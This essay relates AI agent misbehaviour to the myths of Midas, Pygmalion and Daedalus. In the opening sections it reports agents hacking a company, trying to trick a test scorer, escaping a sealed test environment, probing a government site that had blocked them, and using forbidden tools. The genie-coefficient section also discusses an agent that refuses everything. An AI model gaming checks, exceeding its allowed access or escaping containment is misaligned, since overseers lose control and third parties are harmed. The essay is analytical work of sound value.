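In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents' most common motive was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. This is the clearest case of disregard, because the agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and they tried to make the cheating look legitimate instead of giving it up. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, instead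 interpret the incident as the AI taking its goal of a high score literally, much as Bacchus took Midas's wish. That describes the goal well enough, but it leaves out the agents' effort to get around the rules of the test. The incident, which happened during a test, is also a problem for Pinker's assumption that testing would come before the harm.

Sometimes a third party has more reason to complain than the user does. Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, discusses a report by the research firm Transluce on agents that had to find one health spending statistic on an Australian government website. When the site blocked them, they probed it for weaknesses and eventually fetched the file, which was public, from another of the agency's servers. Schneier thinks newspapers were wrong to present this as a cyberattack. He has a point, since the agents stole no secrets,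 but they disregarded the site's owner by continuing after the site had blocked them. Whether they also disregarded their user depends on whether the user would have minded.

### The genie coefficient

In July 2026, Raghavan and Schneier proposed replacing such anecdotes with a number, the genie coefficient, which would measure how far an agent strayed from what its user meant. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how far a distribution of income is from perfect equality.

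They divide the failures into two kinds. In a *Dionysus* failure, named after the Greek Bacchus, the agent takes the request too literally and does something the user never intended. For example, someone asks it to deal with spam calls, and it changes their phone number. In a *golem* failure, the agent delivers the right thing by harmful means. Someone asks for a concert ticket, and it poses as millions of buyers and crowds everyone else out of the queue. In Jewish legend, the golem was a clay figure that protected its community in Prague until somebody had to stop it. One task can involve both failures. Andrew's agent, for example, may have taken a question too literally and then harmed a stranger to answer it.

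The Midas comparison does not fit ordinary errors, such as an agent giving you second-quarter figures when you asked for the third quarter's. It also does not fit cases in which an outsider tricks the agent with planted instructions. The PocketOS deletion may not fit either, even though Raghavan and Schneier open their Lawfare article with it, because an agent that misjudged what a command would do made an ordinary error.

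The standard is the law's "reasonable person". An agent passes if it acted on the request as such a person would have understood it. Human judges have to decide, and they will sometimes disagree. Raghavan and Schneier hope that courts could use this standard too. They argue that if an AI acts against the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's and not the user's. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that people who choose to use unreliable tools should answer for the results. Two months later, Schneier complained that talk of AI "going rogue" takes responsibility away from the people who prompted it. He was thinking mainly of AI companies, but a court cannot fine an AI, so the two positions still need reconciling.

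To run the test, researchers would put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse, and give it tasks with a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Researchers could also repeat one request in several situations where the sensible response differs. To see which limits restrain the model, they would test it in different *harnesses*, the ordinary software that controls which tools a model can use and how much it may do without checking back.

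Raghavan and Schneier give no formula for the score, but they say testers should score the Dionysus and golem failures separately and together, judge an agent by its worst behaviour, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Testers should also check that the agent gets its work done. A made-up example shows why. Three agents each attempt 100 tasks, a Dionysus failure does 1 unit of harm, and a golem failure does 50.

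| Agent | Tasks done properly | Dionysus failures | Golem failures | Total failures | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 59 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C (refuses everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A looks twice as good as B on a simple count, but about three times as bad when failures are weighted by harm, because of a single golem failure. C gets a perfect score on both measures and is useless, which is why Raghavan and Schneier oppose reporting genie behaviour by itself. The ranking of A and B, however, depends entirely on the weight of 50, which someone has to choose.

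Sealing the test environment may be harder than it sounds. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment. A good genie test would encourage similar escapes because it would include strong temptations and some impossible tasks.

Nobody appears to have run a test of genie behaviour yet. At the end of September Schneier wrote that he still wanted to measure it, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. Researchers have tested AI systems for reward hacking in coding and for unpredictable behaviour in customer support, and Britain's AI Security Institute has started tracking cheating in evaluations. Raghavan and Schneier regard these as separate efforts that nobody has yet connected.

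Two other benchmarks from 2026 come close to testing how well AI handles unstated context. *You Know What I Mean* tests *conversational reference grounding*, which means working out what a user is referring to. The best agent, which ran on Google's Gemini-3-Flash, succeeded in 67% of 400 examples, and Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded in 63.25%. These results support Raghavan and Schneier up to a point, but some of the failures had little to do with understanding. For example, one small model didn't use its tools at all in about two thirds of the examples. Newer models have also overtaken the ones in this test.

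*EVIDENT* (2026) suggests the opposite. It scores agents separately on whether they understand a user's goal on a website and whether they support their choice with evidence from the page. In English, Gemini scored 94.1% on the goal and 55.9% on the evidence, and Claude scored 91.2% and 36.8%. The agents mostly understood what the user wanted but often failed to check the facts. An AI model did the grading, and the scores changed when the researchers tried other AI graders. Neither benchmark offers the agent a harmful shortcut, so neither can produce a genie coefficient.

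Even a finished genie benchmark would not settle the argument between Pinker and Yudkowsky, because it sorts failures by what went wrong and not by why. An agent might hack an airline to book a flight because it does not recognize that the passenger would object, or because the passenger's objections carry no weight in its choice. Researchers could tell these apart by describing the plan to the same model in a separate session and asking whether a reasonable user would accept it. If the model answers yes, the agent probably misunderstood. If it answers no and the agent carries out the plan anyway, the agent probably understood the objection and disregarded it. Raghavan and Schneier already cite one case of disregard, in which AI systems under pressure used tools that people had explicitly told them not to use. Repeating the test on increasingly capable models would show whether disregard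 declines along with misunderstanding, as Pinker would expect, or persists after misunderstanding has declined.

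## Tales about makers: Pygmalion, Daedalus and Icarus

Pygmalion and Daedalus make things, whereas Midas only makes a wish, so their stories suit arguments about the people who build AI and how their creations affect everyone else. Writers use Pygmalion's statue to explain why people see a mind in a convincing likeness, to argue that artificial women displace real ones, and to ask whether a created thing might have wishes of its own. Daedalus and Icarus come up in debates about how far to take a new technology.

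### Seeing a mind in the machine

Pygmalion carved the statue himself, but knowing how it was made did not make him admit that it was ivory. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw something similar at MIT in the 1960s, after he wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room.

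ELIZA followed simple rules. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords, changing "my" to "your", and repeating the user's sentence, often as a question. It also stored some phrases for later. In Weizenbaum's published example, a woman says "my boyfriend made me come here". When she later types only "Bullies", the program finds no keyword, so it retrieves the stored phrase and asks a question that sounds perceptive, whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there.

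The *Eliza effect* is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding or feeling than it has. The name comes indirectly from Ovid, through Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1913), in which a professor of phonetics called Higgins bets that he can teach Eliza Doolittle, a London flower seller, to pass as a duchess. Weizenbaum named his program after her because its users could keep improving its language, as a teacher would.

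In *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, the literary scholar Sarah Dillon argues that Weizenbaum took the name and ignored the point of the play. Shaw's Liza insists that she has feelings like anyone else, while Higgins treats her as something he has made and soon relies on her to fetch his slippers and remember his appointments. Dillon finds the same pattern in Weizenbaum's work. The program has a woman's name while its programmer controls it, but becomes the male DOCTOR when it treats an unhappy woman. Weizenbaum's chief example of a deluded user is his secretary. Dillon also sees the pattern in assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which companies launched with women's names and voices, while systems that give legal or financial advice are more often male.

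This is a fair criticism of the names and voices, but changing them would not get rid of the Eliza effect, because a gender-neutral assistant would still seem to be listening. Dillon accepts this and cites research by Clifford Nass and Scott Brave showing that people apply the same social rules to an artificial voice as to a human one. Dillon also rejects the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's description of the effect as an accidental result of loose language, because researchers and companies gain when people overrate their programs.

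The effect has become harder to identify since the 1960s. Weizenbaum could show that ELIZA understood nothing by explaining its rules. Today's chatbots can do much that ELIZA could not, so a user who credits one with some understanding may be right, and there is no agreed test for whether it feels anything. *Misidentification's Promise* defends the possibility of mistaking a machine for a person, because it makes people reconsider what they count as human. That is a reasonable defence of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. But Pygmalion's statue became a woman only because Venus intervened, so the defence is less comforting for someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot.

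### The statue instead of a woman

Near the end of Shaw's play, Liza tells Higgins that he already has recordings of her voice. If he feels lonely without her, she says, "you can turn the machine on. It's got no feelings to hurt". Higgins protests that he would miss her soul, but he goes on giving her orders.

Lelia Erscoi, Annelies Kleinherenbrink and Olivia Guest named this kind of substitution in *Pygmalion Displacement* (2023). Pygmalion displacement is the replacement of women by machines presented as human, and they argue that it makes the women seem less human. They propose ten questions for detecting it. Three are about whether the machine has a feminine form, looks or sounds white, and seems human because of its femininity. Five are about whether it drives women out of work, competes with them, makes them seem less intelligent or less like full persons, hides the diversity of real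 people, or makes women act like robots. The other two are about whether users form a social bond with it and whether it serves men's psychological needs.

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from the history of work. Before "computer" meant a machine, it meant a person who did calculations, and in the twentieth century that person was often a woman. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) describes how electronic computers took over this work and helped to erase the women from the historical record. At NASA, engineers asked one of these women, Katherine Johnson, to check a trajectory that the new machine had calculated. This case only partly fits the Pygmalion story, because nobody fell in love with the machine or gave it a woman's body.

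Guest distinguishes between machines that neutrally replace human work and those that harmfully displace it. Alarm clocks are a neutral replacement for knocker-uppers, the people workers once relied on to wake them. Displacement does harm, usually by taking away people's skills and hiding the labour that goes into the machine. Guest puts chatbot companionship in the harmful group, arguing that if users know a chatbot is not a person, it will do little for their loneliness, and if they think it is one, something worse has gone wrong. The first claim is doubtful, since people take comfort from novels and diaries without mistaking them for friends.

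Replika, an app in which people design a companion and talk to it, is a useful test case for three of the ten questions. Users choose the companion's gender, so whether it has a feminine form depends on them. In an interview for *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 40-year-old woman said that men had overrun the online Replika communities and personalized their companions as women. For many users the answer is therefore yes, though they share responsibility for that choice with the company. The question about social bonds is easier to answer. *Ideal technologies, ideal women* studied a Reddit community where people discuss how to train a Replika as a romantic partner, and found that their ideas about AI were closely connected to their ideas about gender.

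Whether Replika competes with women is much harder to answer. An essay in the feminist magazine DAME, *Women's "Fatal Flaw" Has Always Been Their Humanity* (2026), asks why a man would look for a human partner when he can own an artificial one who never ages or talks back. The woman interviewed for *Digital Companionship* feared that men would get used to treating women the way they treat their chatbots. Both worries are plausible, but neither is evidence that Replika competes with women. Ovid's Pygmalion had given up on women before he started carving, so the statue did not take him away from anyone. Men who turn to a companion app may likewise have stopped dating already, and researchers would have to follow them over time to find out. They would also need to include the women who use these apps, who are easy to overlook when the question is whether the apps compete with women.

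*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to pictures. It examined popular adapters, small add-ons that make an image generator produce a particular style or subject. Many reduced women to sexualized body parts, which the paper connects with Pygmalion's preference for a statue over real women. (The paper makes him a king and the statue marble, but neither detail is in Ovid.) People often build adapters from pictures of real women who never agreed to it, a harm the comparison leaves out because Pygmalion's statue copied no living woman.

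### What the statue wants

The classicist Hunter Gardner, in *Pygmalion and His Ivory Maiden in Twenty-first Century Science Fiction*, is more interested in the statue's point of view. Ovid's line about the statue's modesty includes the words *velle moveri* (10.251), which can mean that she wants to move or that she wants to be moved. In Gardner's reading, Ovid suggests that the statue may have wishes and immediately withdraws the suggestion, leaving the reader to wonder whether she does.

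The other phrase comes from Ovid's comparison of the ivory to wax, which "grows more usable with use" (10.286). Gardner connects this with AI systems that develop through contact with people. In the film *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system who tells him she is evolving every minute. But she learns from many people besides Theodore, and turns out to have hundreds of other lovers.

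*Ex Machina* (2014) is closer to Ovid's plot. Nathan, a technology tycoon, has built a robot called Ava and asks a programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she is conscious. Caleb grows attracted to her and asks whether Nathan programmed her to flirt. Nathan says no, but Caleb cannot check. Ava eventually escapes, leaving Caleb locked in the building. On her way out she covers herself with skin and clothes from Nathan's earlier robots. Pygmalion dressed his statue, but Ava dresses herself, which Gardner interprets as a step towards freedom. She then sees the sky for the first time, as Ovid's bride does, but with no lover in view.

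Gardner does not claim that the films deliberately allude to Ovid, only that reading them beside his poem is productive. *Frankenstein* came between Ovid and the films, and Pandora, the first woman in Greek myth, is a rival model for Ava. The Latin also calls for some caution, because strictly it is the wax in Ovid's comparison that grows more usable, rather than the statue, and the statue's wish is only something "you would believe". Real chatbots also differ from Samantha in that the model behind one usually stays the same during a conversation and changes when its company trains it again. Use therefore makes it more useful in ways that the company chooses.

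The Eliza effect is a reason for caution about this reading, because people tend to see wishes where there are none. A chatbot's statement that it wants something is weak evidence, because a program trained on human writing will produce such statements whether or not it wants anything. Ava's escape looks like better evidence, since she stops trying to please Caleb, the man she has charmed, but it may also have been an objective given to her by her maker, Nathan, who designed the test to see whether she would use Caleb to get out.

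### An experiment with the Pygmalion plot

Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, tested how people and language models tell the story when the prompt doesn't mention Pygmalion. For *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), 250 American crowdworkers each wrote a short story in June 2019, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced 40 each in March 2023. One prompt said that a human created an artificial human and fell in love with it. In the other, a second human fell in love with the creation. Neither prompt specified the characters' genders.

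The people mostly chose the traditional casting. The artificial human was female in 68.8% of their stories, and the creator was a woman in only 10%. GPT-4 made the creator a woman in 21 of its 40 stories and wrote 10 same-sex romances (25%), compared with 7.3% of the human stories. Its descriptions were more conventional than its casting. Across both models, the stories praised male and female creations equally often for intelligence, but mentioned beauty 19 times for the females and 3 times for the males.

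The two sets also treated love differently. Human writers brought in loneliness, grief and violence. In one story, a man rebuilds a partner who died in a fire, and comes to see that she is no more real than the photograph by his bed. In another, a woman builds the perfect man and a man builds the perfect woman, and the two creations meet while shopping and fall in love with each other. The models' stories usually presented love between humans and machines as a triumph over prejudice, and often ended by stating that love knows no boundaries.

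Beguš concludes that the Pygmalion myth is deeply embedded in the imagination of both people and models. However, the prompts supplied most of the plot, so the stories were likely to resemble the myth. The presence of science or technology in every story is more telling, because the prompts asked for neither. The influences participants named most often were *Her* and *Ex Machina*, so they may have known the plot from films rather than from Ovid. The comparison between people and models is also rough, because nearly four years separate the two sets of stories. The models are now old, and when Beguš tried GPT-4 again in May 2024, some of its stories already had more dialogue and real settings.

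In *Artificial Humanities*, Beguš (2025) goes further and argues that such fiction helped push AI towards imitating people. Beguš wants developers to design AI as something fundamentally nonhuman, even if users still see it as humanlike. The historical claim has some support, since the founder of Replika and the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia have both acknowledged drawing on fiction. But a language model trained on human writing would sound human even if nobody had told the story of Pygmalion. Beguš's advice is easier to follow for names, faces and voices, which companies choose, than for the language itself.

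### Daedalus and Icarus

The best-known modern argument over Daedalus and Icarus was about science rather than AI. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper called *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to a discussion society in Cambridge. He admired Daedalus as a scientist whom the gods never punished, and joked that Daedalus invented flying to escape the king's cuts to his research budget. Haldane predicted that windmills would make hydrogen for fuel and that people would grow babies outside the womb. He did not think science was safe, and expected it to magnify injustices until people could no longer bear them and ended them.

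The philosopher Bertrand Russell, no relation to Stuart Russell, replied in 1924 with *Icarus, or the Future of Science*. His long experience of governments made him fear that they would use science to strengthen whoever was already in power. Daedalus taught his son Icarus to fly, and Icarus died through his own rashness. Russell feared the same fate for the populations whom scientists had taught to fly. He thought science had given people more power to act on their hatreds without making them kinder. He imagined physiologists injecting the world's rulers with a drug to make them benevolent, but thought the physiologists would do this only if they had first taken the drug themselves.

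Haldane and Russell wrote about two decades before the first electronic computers, but people still have the same disagreement about AI. Haldane thought dangerous power might force people to behave better, while Russell thought rival groups would use it against each other first. Russell's joke about the drug also applies to building a benevolent machine, since the builders would have to want one.

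AIs with these names appear mostly in fiction. In the video game *Deus Ex* (2000), an AI called Daedalus turns against the conspirators who built it. They set a second AI, Icarus, against it, and the two merge into a third called Helios, after the Greek sun god. In an online retelling of the myth, Icarus's wings work, and he reaches the sun and gains superintelligence. This shifts the danger from Icarus, who dies in Ovid when his wings fail, to everyone else, who must worry about what he does next.

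People who use the tale as a warning also disagree about what went wrong. The usual moral is that Icarus was at fault for flying too high. Bertrand Russell also blamed the flyers, by which he meant whole societies. One could just as easily blame Daedalus, who gave a child a dangerous device and relied on a spoken warning to keep him safe. The film director Stanley Kubrick suggested in 1997 that the moral might be to forget the wax and feathers and "do a better job on the wings".

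Ovid gives some support to each of these views. The design is sound within limits, but Daedalus has no way of keeping his son within them. With AI, nobody knows what the safe limits are. Kubrick's advice also assumes that somebody survives to build the next pair of wings, as Daedalus did. Icarus fell alone, and the ploughman watching from the ground was in no danger. If an AI disaster would harm people who never chose to take the risk, the tale understates what is at stake.

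Alignment researchers make little use of these tales. Icarus is usually mentioned in passing as an image of overreach, and no formal work on him compares with the theorem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced with the story of Midas. They probably know Daedalus best as the name of the academic journal that published Stuart Russell's *If We Succeed*.

Part of the reason may be that Daedalus gives correct instructions and Icarus ignores them, so better wording would not have saved him. The tale is therefore a poor illustration of the King Midas problem, but a good one of the gap between understanding and caring that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.
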